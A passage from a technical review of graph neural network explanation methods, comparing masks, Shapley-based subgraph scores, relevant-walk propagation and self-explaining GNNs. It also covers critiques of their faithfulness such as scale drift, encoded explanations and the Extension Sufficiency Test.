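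Allowing additions can produce useless advice, such as that a link to a billionaire would get Alice her loan. Zhang and colleagues therefore penalise additions that make a node's connections look unnatural. A minimal change can also expose a weakness in the model instead of the evidence behind its decision. If one arbitrary new link reverses a fraud alert, the counterfactual is accurate, but we learn more from it about the model's fragility than about why the model raised the alert.

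### Why masks can mislead

A GNN trained on ordinary graphs has never processed an edge at 0.7 strength, and its output on such an edge may be a poor guide to how it treats whole edges. Gradient descent optimises the mask on this soft graph, but the user sees only the edges left after thresholding. In the four-neighbour example, a size penalty of 0.03 gives the +1 neighbour a best mask value of about 0.48, ignoring the penalty for indecision, so a threshold of 0.4 would keep that neighbour and one of 0.5 would remove it. Running the GNN on the final subgraph at least shows whether it still makes the same prediction.

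Keeping or deleting whole edges doesn't entirely solve the problem, because deleting bonds can leave a molecule that could not exist. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, argue that a model can make its original prediction on such off-distribution graphs for the wrong reasons.

They also found that GNNExplainer can give different explanations for the same prediction when it starts from different random values. In one example, a GNN classified a film review as positive, using a graph of the grammatical links between the review's words. The review said that the film wouldn't win any Academy Awards but would "definitely win some hearts". The first run highlighted that phrase, while the second highlighted "win academy awards", which looks like praise only because the explanation leaves out the review's "isn't".

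The researchers measured the problem by running each method five times and comparing the six highest-ranked edges. They counted the edges that appeared in only one of the two explanations being compared, so replacing one edge counts as two differences.

| Method | Planted grids | Molecules |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 4.39 | 4.78 |
| GNNExplainer with alignment | 2.21 | 3.95 |
| PGExplainer | 1.38 | 3.42 |
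| PGExplainer with alignment | 0.13 | 1.86 |

On average, GNNExplainer replaced more than two of its top six edges between runs. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called *alignment*, which adds a penalty when the GNN's internal vectors for the subgraph differ from those for the full graph, so the subgraph has to produce a similar computation as well as the same answer.

An explanation can be consistent without being faithful. In another test, a GNN had to identify a pattern attached to a larger base graph. In its biased training data, each pattern usually appeared with the same type of base. The GNN was 99.4% accurate on similar data but only 76.5% accurate when patterns and bases were paired at random, so it had partly relied on the base. PGExplainer's explanations didn't reveal this shortcut. They ranked the pattern's edges above the others about as clearly for this GNN (AUROC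 0.748) as for one trained without the bias (0.711).

Alignment lowered the biased GNN's score to 0.266, correctly drawing attention to the base. This may be an overcorrection, because a GNN that ignored the pattern would have been right only about a third of the time on randomly paired data.

In *NICE*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) identify a further problem, which they call *scale drift*. Multiplying a message by 0.5 removes part of its information but also reduces its squared length to a quarter. If five of ten equally strong messages have a mask value of 0.5 and the rest stay intact, the average squared length in that layer falls to 62.5% of its normal value. The GNN then receives unusually weak signals, and its prediction may change because they are weak rather than because information is missing. In experiments, the gap between masked and normal signal strength appeared in the first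 layer and persisted or widened in later ones. It occurred even when the mask marked the correct edges.

Their alternative mixes each message with random noise of the same length:

$$\tilde{m} = \sqrt{\rho} \, m + \sqrt{1 - \rho} \; \varepsilon$$

The vector $\varepsilon$ is as long as $m$ but points in a random direction, and $\rho$ sets how much of the original message remains. The mixture's squared length is the same on average for any $\rho$. NICE first learns how much of each message must remain to preserve the GNN's prediction, then scores the edges with a form of integrated gradients that runs from pure noise to the learned mixture.

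NICE had the highest AUROC on each of eight molecular datasets with labelled explanations. Plain edge gradients ranked fourth of ten methods overall, and GNNExplainer ranked ninth, ahead of only random scores. These rankings measure faithfulness only if the GNN used the substructures that the labels mark.

One of the paper's experiments also raises doubts about the noise itself, which kept the GNN's predictions stable but hardly distinguished correct explanations from random ones. When the researchers kept the labelled edges of molecules and corrupted the rest, the prediction for one task fell by 0.57 with ordinary masks but by only 0.02 with noise, which they present as an advantage. Keeping random edges instead gave nearly the same results, 0.59 with masks and 0.04 with noise. On a second task, noise lowered the prediction by 0.14 with the labelled edges and 0.13 with random ones. A useful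 perturbation should lower the prediction more when the wrong edges are kept.

Explanations of GNNs are also fragile under adversarial attacks, which are changes to the input designed to mislead. Li, Pang and colleagues found this in *Graph Neural Network Explanations Are Fragile* (2024), which He, Mishne and colleagues cite. Anyone who uses these explanations to justify decisions should therefore consider who can alter the graph.

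### Comparing edge gradients with random edges

Edge gradients avoid the random starts and penalties of learned masks, but their quality varies with the model. In *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the same gradient method to eight graph-learning models on eight datasets. For each prediction, they selected the 10% of nearby edges with the highest gradient scores. They measured how necessary and sufficient these edges were for the prediction, compared with the same number of random edges. An advantage of 0 points means the gradients did no better than random selection.

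The average advantage was 31.3 points for GFT, 27.2 for GraphSAGE, 24.3 for GIT, and 14.0 or less for each of the other five models. GraphSAGE is an established GNN, while GFT and GIT are newer models trained for use on many kinds of graph. The advantage also varied by dataset. For GAT, a GNN that uses attention, it was 25.8 points on a network of Wikipedia articles but only 3.4 on one of the citation networks.

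A bank that wants to use edge gradients to justify fraud alerts would need to repeat the comparison against random edges on its own model and data.

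## Graphs: scoring subgraphs and paths

Edge gradients and most learned masks score each edge separately, so they can't show that several edges matter only together. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a molecule contains a complete ring of three bonds and 0 otherwise. Leave-one-out gives each bond a score of 1, and the Shapley value gives each 1/3. A second classifier that adds 1/3 for every bond has the same Shapley values, although completing the ring has no extra effect on its output. To show that the bonds matter only together in the first classifier, an explanation has to score groups of edges or nodes.

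### Searching for the best subgraph

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, proposed SubgraphX, which scores whole subgraphs. It considers only connected ones, since scattered pieces are hard to interpret. There are usually too many to score them all, so it uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from game-playing programs:

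1. Start from the full graph.
2. Form smaller candidates, each by removing one node and its edges. If a removal splits the graph, keep the largest piece.
3. Score the candidates and move to one of them, favouring those with high scores, good results in earlier rounds or few visits so far.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the subgraph is within a size limit set by the user, then credit its score to every step on the route.
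5. Begin again from the full graph. After 20 rounds (the number in the experiments), return the best small subgraph.

The score is an estimated Shapley value that treats the subgraph $G_S$ as one player and each nearby node as another:

$$\phi(G_S) \approx \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[ f(S_t \cup G_S) - f(S_t) \big]$$

Each $S_t$ is a random set of nodes within $L$ steps of the subgraph, where $L$ is the number of layers in the GNN. Absent nodes keep their edges but have all their features set to zero.

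In the ring example, suppose that blanking any of the three atoms breaks the ring. The three atoms together score 1, because adding them always completes the ring. Any two of them score 1/2, because they complete it only when the third is already present. The search therefore ranks the whole ring above any two of its atoms. But if the user allows five atoms, the search stops at five and can return the ring plus two irrelevant neighbours, which also scores 1.

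Yuan and colleagues used 100 samples per score. Because the outputs are probabilities, each difference lies between −1 and 1, so the standard error is at most 0.1. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error is 0.03, and two subgraphs whose true scores differ by 0.02 can easily be ranked in the wrong order. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also favours subgraphs whose scores were overestimated. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples.

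Each sample requires two model runs, and the experiments tried up to 12 removals per step. A single descent from 25 atoms to 5 can therefore take about 44,000 runs. The table gives the average time per molecule for 50 molecules of about 25 atoms, and the fall in the predicted probability when the explanation is removed.

| Method | Time | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 77.8 s | 0.55 |
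| SubgraphX, sampling from all nodes | 865.4 s | 0.53 |
| GNNExplainer | 16.2 s | 0.19 |
| PGExplainer | 0.02 s, after 362 s of training | 0.18 |

Yuan and colleagues attribute the elevenfold speedup to sampling only from nearby nodes, but the slower version also used 1,000 samples per score instead of 100, which accounts for most of the difference. The test also favors SubgraphX, which gives high scores to subgraphs that change the output when added or removed, while the two mask methods select edges that preserve the prediction.

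### Shapley values for nodes and features

A prediction about one node also depends on that node's own features. *GraphSVX* (Duval and Malliaros, 2021) scores these features together with the surrounding nodes. It draws random subsets of both, runs the GNN on each, and fits a linear surrogate to the outputs, weighting the subsets much as Kernel SHAP does so that the surrogate's coefficients approximate Shapley values. It replaces an absent feature with its average and cuts all the edges of an absent node. If this cuts off a distant node that is still present, GraphSVX restores the shortest path from that node to the target but gives the nodes along the path average features.

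With 10 features and 15 neighbours, there are $2^{25}$ subsets, or about 34 million. GraphSVX varies the features only when all neighbours are absent, and the neighbours only when all features are present. This leaves $2^{10} + 2^{15} = 33{,}792$ subsets, from which it samples.

The shortcut can change how GraphSVX divides credit. Suppose a model flags a bank account only if it has both an unusual balance and a suspicious contact. The balance and the contact each have a Shapley value of 1/2. With the shortcut, GraphSVX gives the balance 0, because it has no effect without the contact, and gives the contact 1. Duval and Malliaros observed identical explanations with and without the shortcut, so such interactions may have been weak in their data. Their proof that the coefficients are Shapley values assumes a linear model, in which parts don't interact.

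The GraphSVX paper added irrelevant features to two citation networks, retrained the GNNs, and found that GraphSVX ranked almost none of these features highly. GraphSVX did about as well with irrelevant nodes, though GNNExplainer came close. The result for nodes assumes that the GNN ignored the irrelevant ones. The paper supports this with their average attention weight, which was 0.11 compared with 0.15 for ordinary nodes, but that difference hardly shows that they had no effect.

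### Exact interactions within a network's reach

GraphSVX would still give each atom of the ring 1/3. A *Möbius interaction* measures what a group contributes beyond the contributions of all its smaller subgroups:

$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |T|} \, v(T)$$

For the ring classifier, the group of all three bonds has an interaction of 1 and every smaller group has 0. For the additive classifier, each single bond has 1/3 and every larger group has 0.

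Computing these interactions normally takes one model run for each of the $2^n$ groups. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025) reduces this number with a method called GraphSHAP-IQ. Each node's final vector depends only on nodes within $L$ steps. If the GNN adds or averages these vectors and applies a linear output layer, its output is therefore a sum of terms that each depend on one neighbourhood, and a group that doesn't fit inside any single neighbourhood has an interaction of exactly zero.

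In a chain of 30 atoms, for example, a one-layer GNN has neighbourhoods of at most three atoms, and only 116 groups need a model run. A two-layer GNN needs 432 runs. Without the shortcut, both would need about a billion.

GraphSHAP-IQ needed 7,693 runs to explain a GNN's correct classification of a real 30-atom molecule as mutagenic. The interactions within the NO₂ groups contributed more than the nitrogen atoms by themselves. In a GNN trained to recognise benzene, the largest positive interaction in a 21-atom molecule was among all six atoms of the benzene ring, which scores for single atoms can't show.

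Thousands of interactions are too many to read, so users usually summarise them, which can hide the ring again. One summary, the Shapley-Taylor index, gives each pair of bonds in the three-bond ring a score of 1/3 when it is limited to pairs.

The computation still grows exponentially with neighbourhood size, so dense graphs and deep networks may need an approximation. With a nonlinear output layer, nodes anywhere in the graph can interact. Muschalik and colleagues warn that SubgraphX and similar methods assume such distant interactions are negligible. Even with a linear output layer, two nodes $2L$ steps apart can interact through a node halfway between them, but SubgraphX considers only nodes within $L$ steps. The interactions are also exact only for the chosen baseline. GraphSHAP-IQ replaces the features of absent atoms with the molecule's average, which may not describe any real atom.

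### Relevance along walks

Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, score the routes that information takes through a GNN. A *walk* lists one node for the input and one for each layer, where each step either moves to a neighbour or stays in place. Their method, GNN-LRP, applies relevance propagation backward along each walk. In a graph convolutional network, a common type of GNN, the basic rule is

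$$R_{jKL\ldots} = \sum_{k \in K} \frac{\lambda_{JK} \, h_j \, w_{jk}}{\sum_{J'} \sum_{j' \in J'} \lambda_{J'K} \, h_{j'} \, w_{j'k}} \, R_{kL\ldots}$$

Here $J$, $K$ and $L$ are nodes in successive layers, $j$ and $k$ are neurons in $J$ and $K$, $h_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, $w_{jk}$ is a learned weight, and $\lambda_{JK}$ is the weight of the edge. The rule divides relevance as ordinary relevance propagation does, but keeps a separate score for every sequence of nodes. In practice, it increases the positive weights to make the scores less noisy.

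In a small example graph, nodes A, B and C form a triangle, and a fourth node D is attached to C. Every node starts with the value 1. Each layer replaces a node's value with the sum of its own and its neighbours' values, and the output is the sum of the final node values. Every walk then has a relevance of 1, so the output equals the number of walks.

| Layers | All walks | Walks inside the ring |
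|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 9 |
| 2 | 38 | 27 |
| 3 | 120 | 81 |
| 7 | 12,096 | 6,561 |

The relevance of a subgraph is the sum of the relevances of the walks that stay inside it. With two layers, the ring has a relevance of 27 and D alone has 1. The other 10 units belong to walks that cross between them. Because this GNN is linear, it would also output 27 if it were given only the ring. In a nonlinear GNN, the subgraph's relevance and the output for the subgraph alone may differ.

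Schnake and colleagues tested the scores by adding nodes to an empty graph to raise the output quickly, and by removing nodes while trying to keep the output stable. GNN-LRP beat GNNExplainer in 11 of 12 comparisons, although many of the margins were small. The exception was adding words in a sentiment model, where GNNExplainer scored 20.23, GNN-LRP 20.05 and a random order 15.27.

### Adding up the walks layer by layer

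GNN-LRP needs a separate backward pass for every walk. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, avoid this when the user wants only the total for a subgraph $S$. Many walks share the same later steps, so the algorithm adds their relevance together before moving back another layer, much as $ab + ac$ can be computed as $a(b + c)$:

$$r^{(l,m)} = \sum_{m' \in S} T^{(l,m,m')} \, r^{(l+1,m')}$$

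The vector $r^{(l,m)}$ holds the relevance at node $m$ in layer $l$, and the matrix $T$ contains the shares from the GNN-LRP rule. For the ring with seven layers, this takes 7 × 9 = 63 transfers between nodes instead of 6,561 walks. Both give the same total, and the computation grows linearly with the number of layers.

The average time to score a five-node subgraph in a synthetic dataset fell from 224 to 4.2 milliseconds for a three-layer GNN. For a seven-layer GNN, it fell from 142 seconds to 9.8 milliseconds, a factor of about 14,000. The algorithm still scores only the subgraph it is given, and the number of possible subgraphs is very large.

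Xiong and colleagues also count walks that pass through the subgraph but spend some steps outside it. They multiply a walk's relevance by $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, for each position outside. In the two-layer example, $\alpha = 0$ gives the ring a score of 27, which is the output for the ring alone. Setting $\alpha = 0.5$ gives 31.25, and $\alpha = 1$ gives 37, which is how far the output falls when the ring is removed. Raising $\alpha$ therefore shifts the score from sufficiency towards necessity. The best value varied with the dataset and the test, and they leave choosing it to future work.

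*Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) gives algorithms for finding the most relevant walks, rather than a total. They are exact for walks through individual neurons but approximate for walks through nodes. The error comes from averaging over each node's neurons in every layer, according to He, Mishne and colleagues. On the task of finding the nearest infected node, their version without this averaging recovered 99.07% of the true paths, compared with 91.12% for the earlier algorithm, in about the same time.

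### Grouping edges before scoring them

*Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces SeeExplainer, which uses less computation to account for edges that act together. The method first divides the graph into groups called granular balls. In a graph of $n$ nodes, it chooses the roughly $\sqrt{n}$ nodes with the most neighbours as centres and assigns the other nodes to them. It then splits a ball in two whenever the edge-to-node ratios of the two parts add up to more than the ratio of the whole ball. Finally, it removes each ball and each edge between balls in turn, and keeps in the explanation those whose removal lowers the model's output by more than removing a single edge does on average.

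The grouping depends only on the shape of the graph, so it can't reflect which edges the GNN combines. A ball consisting of a three-atom ring has a ratio of 1 and stays whole, because splitting it gives 1/2 + 0. A six-atom ring also has a ratio of 1, but splitting it into halves of three atoms gives 2/3 + 2/3, so the rule splits it. The rule could therefore split benzene, the standard example of atoms that matter together.

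SeeExplainer scored highest on all ten datasets with both types of GNN. The score was the fall in output after removing the explanation minus the fall after keeping only the explanation. On one mutagenicity dataset, SeeExplainer scored 78.6 and the next-best method scored 55.6. But the other methods had to produce explanations of five fixed sizes, while SeeExplainer used the same explanation throughout. SeeExplainer's threshold is also lenient, since removing a group of bonds usually changes the output more than removing one, and larger explanations have an advantage on this measure. The comparison did not include SubgraphX or GNN-LRP.

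### From a highlighted substructure to an antibiotic

Chemists can use a highlighted substructure as a hypothesis, even when they don't know how faithful it is. *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, a 2024 *Nature* study by Felix Wong and colleagues, took this approach. According to the 2026 review *Addressing antimicrobial resistance*, the team trained GNNs on measurements of antibiotic activity and toxicity to human cells for 39,312 compounds, then made predictions for 12,076,365 others.

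Graph explanation algorithms identified substructures that could explain why certain compounds were predicted to have high activity and low toxicity. The researchers used these substructures to define possible classes of antibiotics and tested 283 compounds in the laboratory. Compounds that worked against *Staphylococcus aureus* were more likely to belong to these classes. One class was effective against MRSA, the drug-resistant form, and reduced the number of bacteria in infected mice. In the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, Wong described "pretty strong evidence" that the compounds work by disrupting the energy gradient across bacterial membranes.

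The experiments tested whether the highlighted substructures kill bacteria, which doesn't depend on whether the GNN used them. An unfaithful explanation could still highlight a substructure that kills bacteria, for instance because it usually occurs alongside the one the GNN relied on. If the GNN's prediction is wrong, chemists who follow even a faithful explanation would end up with a compound that doesn't kill bacteria.

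Justifying a prediction by a substructure requires evidence about the GNN itself, not just agreement with chemistry. In examples of mutagenic molecules, SubgraphX highlighted carbon rings, GraphSHAP-IQ highlighted NO₂ groups, and the faster form of GNN-LRP highlighted an NO₂ group together with the neighbouring ring. All three explanations are chemically reasonable, and because the GNNs differed, each could be faithful to its own GNN. A chemist could test such an explanation by replacing the highlighted group with another that keeps the molecule valid, then checking whether the prediction changes more than it does after similar replacements elsewhere in the molecule.

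## Graph networks that output their own explanations

A *self-explaining GNN* makes the explanation part of the prediction, so that nobody has to work out afterwards which substructure the network used. One network, the extractor $e$, scores the nodes or edges of a graph $G$ and selects a subgraph. Another network, the classifier $g$, predicts from that subgraph:

$$f(G) = g(e(G))$$

*How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) found limitations in several of these networks and in the measures of faithfulness, although the design seems to guarantee faithfulness because the classifier can't use anything it doesn't receive. The design should also cope better with incomplete graphs than an ordinary GNN, since the classifier trains on selected subgraphs.

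### GSAT: edges that disappear at random

*Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (Miao, Liu and Li, 2022) argues that masks learned for an already trained GNN are unreliable partly because the GNN wasn't trained with the mask. On a dataset of mutagenic molecules, PGExplainer and GraphMask gave good explanations after 5 to 10 passes through the data. With more training their loss kept falling, but the explanations became much worse. A user without labelled explanations wouldn't know when to stop training.

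Their alternative, graph stochastic attention or GSAT, trains the extractor and the classifier together. As in PGExplainer, a small network scores each edge from the vectors of its two end nodes, and GSAT uses the score as a probability $p_{uv}$. During training, the edge stays in the graph with that probability and otherwise disappears. The classifier predicts from the edges that remain. Training minimises

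$$-\log P(y \mid G_S) + \beta \sum_{u,v} c(p_{uv}), \qquad c(q) = (1 - q) \ln \frac{1 - q}{1 - r} + q \ln \frac{q}{r}$$

where $G_S$ is the randomly thinned graph and $r$ is a default probability. The function $c$ charges for every edge whose probability differs from the default. With $r = 0.7$, an edge at 0.7 costs nothing, an edge that always stays costs 0.36, and an edge that always disappears costs 1.20. Edges that don't help the prediction therefore settle near 0.7, while those the classifier needs every time rise towards 1 and form the explanation.

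GSAT sets no limit on the size of the explanation. Miao and colleagues point out that the chemical groups that make a molecule less soluble range from a single chlorine atom to C₁₀H₉, and that one molecule may have several such groups in different places. On eight datasets, GSAT ranked the known explanatory edges up to 20% better than earlier methods and predicted up to 5% more accurately.

However, with $r = 0.7$, an edge outside the explanation still reaches the classifier 70% of the time during training, which weakens the argument that the classifier can use only the highlighted edges.

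### DIR: swapping the rest of the graph

Self-explaining GNNs can also learn shortcuts. If 90% of the house-shaped patterns in the training data sit on a tree-shaped base, for example, the extractor could select the tree instead of the house. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks*, try to prevent this with a method called DIR:

1. Score every edge and keep a fixed share of the highest-scoring ones, such as 40%, as the explanation.
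2. Store the leftover parts of all the training graphs.
3. Combine each explanation with leftovers from other graphs and measure the prediction error each time.
4. Adjust the network to reduce both the average error and its variance across the swaps:

$$\mathbb{E}_s[\mathcal{R}_s] + \lambda \, \mathrm{Var}_s[\mathcal{R}_s]$$

Here $\mathcal{R}_s$ is the error with leftover part $s$. Errors of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 have the same average as errors of 0, 0 and 0.6, but DIR scores the constant errors as better because their variance is 0 instead of 0.08. After training, DIR predicts from the selected subgraph alone.

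The fixed share is a crude limit, because an explanation containing 40% of the edges has to include irrelevant ones if the relevant pattern contains only 10%. The swaps also happen after the extractor makes its selection, so they can't reveal what information the selection itself carries.

### A code made of two nodes

The extractor reads the whole graph, and its choice of subgraph can tell the classifier the answer. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, demonstrate this with graphs of randomly connected red and blue nodes. The task is to decide whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, both unconnected to the rest, which have no bearing on the answer. The following network is always right:

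$$e(G) = \begin{cases} \text{green node} & \text{if red} \geq \text{blue} \\ \text{violet node} & \text{if blue} > \text{red} \end{cases} \qquad g(R) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } R \text{ is the green node} \\ 1 & \text{if } R \text{ is the violet node} \end{cases}$$

For a graph with 12 blue and 9 red nodes, the extractor counts the colours and outputs the violet node. The classifier has learned that violet means "more blue" and answers correctly. It receives only the explanation, as designed, but the extractor has already solved the task. The user sees only a violet node, which every graph with the opposite answer also contains. Another network could swap the two codes, so that violet means "more red", and be just as accurate.

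Comparing the full graphs would expose the code, because each contains one green and one violet node whatever the answer. Training a new classifier on the explanations wouldn't, since the selected colour predicts the answer perfectly.

### When a code is an optimal solution

Azzolin and colleagues prove that such codes can be optimal for five types of self-explaining GNN. These include GSAT and SMGNN, which directly penalises the size of the explanation. The theorem makes four assumptions:

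- The graph completely determines the correct label.
- The extractor is *hard*, meaning that it gives each node either the full score or the method's minimum score and nothing in between.
- The explanation contains at least one node.
- Every graph contains an *anchor set*, a set of nodes with one for each class, like the green and violet nodes.

Under these assumptions, an extractor that uses the anchor nodes as a code and a classifier that decodes it together achieve the lowest possible expected loss. The classification error is zero because the code always gives the right label. In GSAT and SMGNN, the penalty is also minimal because no nonempty explanation is smaller than one node. An explanation that showed all the red and blue nodes would have a higher loss.

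The theorem extends to codes made of larger subgraphs. Each class needs its own set of these subgraphs, and every graph must contain at least one from its class's set, but no single subgraph has to appear in every graph. If the subgraphs are no larger than the real evidence, using them as a code gives a loss at least as low as showing that evidence.

The theorem doesn't prove that training will find such a code, or that a particular GNN can compute it. In the experiments, every layer gave each node a sum over the whole graph, so information about the colour counts could reach the isolated green and violet nodes. A GNN that sends messages only along edges couldn't get this information to them, although it could still use connected nodes as a code.

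### What ordinary training produces

To find out whether codes arise without any manipulation, Azzolin and colleagues trained three networks with their usual objectives, using settings that favoured small explanations. They applied their own test, EST, which rejects an explanation if removing parts of the graph outside it can change the prediction. They didn't test explanations from networks that had failed to learn the task. The table gives each network's accuracy, followed by the share of its explanations that EST rejected.

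| Task | GSAT | DIR | SMGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| More blue or red nodes | 100.0%; 59.3% | 98.0%; 70.2% | 98.9%; 86.8% |
| Digit images as graphs | 94.7%; 2.4% | 20.0%; – | 86.8%; 99.5% |
| Mutagenic molecules | 80.6%; 64.5% | 53.5%; – | 77.9%; 75.2% |
| Film reviews as graphs | 84.0%; 0.0% | 82.5%; 49.5% | 83.0%; 4.3% |

High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the explanations are good. SMGNN was almost always right about the colours, but EST rejected most of its explanations. The rejection rate varied by about 20 points between training runs. In one run, SMGNN highlighted the green and violet nodes when red was in the majority and nothing when blue was. An empty explanation can also serve as a code, although the theorem doesn't cover that case.

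Some rejected explanations are incomplete rather than codes. In one run on the colour task, GSAT usually highlighted a single node of the majority colour. That node is relevant, but highlighting it alone hides that the network has to compare all the red and blue nodes. GNNExplainer's single black edge had the same fault in the test by Schlichtkrull and colleagues.

Low rejection rates also need interpretation, because a model can achieve them by highlighting much of its input. On digit images, GSAT had a rejection rate of 2.4% because it highlighted the whole digit and some background, which together contain most of the evidence. On film reviews, it highlighted every word, so its explanations could not be rejected, but they didn't show the user which words mattered. SMGNN had a slightly higher rejection rate on the same reviews, but its explanations were more informative because they highlighted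 emotional words.

Some self-explaining GNNs learn *prototypes*, typical patterns for each class, which might explain a whole class instead of one prediction. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested this by masking the highest-weighted prototypes, and concluded that the prototypes of two such networks, ProtGNN and PGIB, don't faithfully explain a class.

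### Testing everything between the explanation and the full graph

EST stands for Extension Sufficiency Test. For an explanation $R$ of a graph $G$, it is the largest change in the prediction over all graphs that contain $R$ and are contained in $G$:

$$\mathrm{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big( f(G), f(G') \big)$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between two outputs. A value of 0 means that no removal outside the explanation can change the prediction.

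Suppose a graph has five red nodes and three blue ones, and the network explains its answer with the green node. Older tests can easily accept this explanation. Given the green node alone, the network counts zero red and zero blue nodes and gives the same answer, so the node looks sufficient. Removing edges has no effect, because the network only counts nodes. Removing the green node also removes the classifier's code, so the node looks necessary too. EST rejects the explanation because it also considers the graph without four of the red nodes, where blue has the majority and the answer changes.

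Large graphs contain too many subgraphs to check them all, so the experiments sampled 50 at random for each explanation. Each sample kept the whole explanation, about half of the other nodes, and about half of the other edges between the remaining nodes. An explanation failed if any of the 50 samples changed the predicted class or made the output very uncertain.

Developers can also deliberately plant irrelevant explanations in a network. Azzolin and colleagues used such networks as a benchmark, on which a good test should reject as many of the explanations as possible. The table gives the percentage that each test rejected, as a range across GSAT, DIR and SMGNN.

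| Test | Colours | Digits | Molecules | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the explanation | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
| Delete the explanation | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| Delete random edges outside it | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Swap the rest with another graph's | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| EST | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

The swap test rejected almost nothing on the colour task, probably because it takes the replacement from a graph with the same label, which has the same majority colour. Its 99% rejection rate on digits and molecules is less impressive because it also rejects good explanations. In a control experiment on colours and digits, it rejected 35% to 93% of explanations that contained all the relevant evidence, while EST rejected only 1% to 7%.

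EST missed about half of the irrelevant explanations on the colour task, and random sampling can explain much of this. If a graph has 60 red and 40 blue nodes, keeping a random half of them gives blue a majority about 1.8% of the time, so 50 attempts have a 59% chance of producing at least one blue majority. With 80 red and 20 blue nodes, 50 attempts practically never produce one. The same code can therefore fail the test on one graph and pass on another. For GSAT, using up to 1,000 random graphs raised the rejection rate only to about 65%.

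EST can also reject a faithful explanation, because removing half of a molecule may produce an off-distribution input. Azzolin and colleagues accept such false alarms because they consider it worse to trust an unfaithful explanation. But EST cannot detect redundancy, since adding irrelevant parts to a sufficient explanation never makes it fail the test. Passing the sampled version is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

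### When the smallest explanation is unfaithful

Small explanations can mislead even without a code. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) defines a *trivial explanation* as a smallest subgraph that receives the same predicted label as the full graph. It proves that GSAT and similar networks reach their lowest loss exactly when they output trivial explanations. The proof assumes a hard extractor, perfect accuracy and a classifier that would also label every full graph correctly. The result doesn't apply to the colour code, because its classifier only recognises green and violet and can't count.

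Trivial explanations work well when the label depends on whether a pattern is present. If a molecule is positive because it contains a certain ring, the ring is the smallest subgraph with the same label. Adding other parts of the molecule can't change the label, and no smaller part of the ring is enough to produce it. Logicians call an explanation with both properties a *prime implicant*. If EST could check every possible graph, it would accept all prime implicants.

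Trivial explanations cause problems with other rules. Suppose one classifier outputs yes if a graph has at least one edge, and another outputs yes if every node has an edge. Both output yes for a triangle, and any single edge is a trivial explanation of either output. The two classifiers have the same trivial explanations for every graph on which they agree, so we can't tell from these explanations which rule a network follows. If a graph has two connected nodes and one isolated node, the stricter classifier outputs no because of the isolated node. But it also outputs no for any of the three nodes taken alone, so a trivial explanation may highlight one of the connected nodes.

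A trivial explanation can even have a faithfulness score of zero. If a network classifies graphs by whether they have at least one edge, and a graph has several, any one edge is sufficient for the prediction but not necessary. Azzolin and colleagues measure faithfulness as the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, which is zero when either is zero. A score of zero seems too harsh here, since the edge is a correct reason for the answer, though not the only one. A stronger objection to trivial explanations is that they can leave it unclear which rule the network uses.

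In the colour task, a prime implicant is more informative. For a graph with three red and two blue nodes, two red nodes guarantee the answer whichever other nodes remain, because red wins ties. But even this explanation doesn't show that the network compares red with blue. Azzolin and colleagues propose pairing the self-explaining GNN with a simple rule-based model for properties that don't depend on the graph's structure. Such a model could express the comparison directly.

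### Running a network on its own explanation

Another check is to give the explanation back to the network and see whether the extractor selects the same subgraph. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, found that it often doesn't. The scores of edges that people had labelled as important stayed fairly stable, while those of unimportant edges changed more. To fix this, they train the network further with a penalty on the difference between the two explanations.

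This *self-consistency* implies faithfulness, in the sense that the explanation alone preserves the prediction. If the extractor selects the same subgraph twice, the classifier receives the same input and gives the same answer. They argue that faithfulness also implies self-consistency, but it doesn't, because two different subgraphs can lead to the same answer. Self-consistency also doesn't rule out a code. In the colour example, the extractor given only the green node counts zero red and zero blue nodes and selects the green node again.

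In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace the changes in edge scores to the messages between nodes. Weakening or removing edges alters the messages that the remaining nodes receive, which changes the node vectors from which the extractor computes its scores. They suggest that some edges get a high or low score because of their own features, while the scores of others depend mainly on their surroundings.

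They use this instability to correct the scores. If $m^{(1)}$ and $m^{(2)}$ are an edge's scores in the first and second explanations, the corrected score is

$$\tilde{m} = \max\big( 0, \; (1 - \eta \, | m^{(1)} - m^{(2)} |) \, m^{(1)} \big)$$

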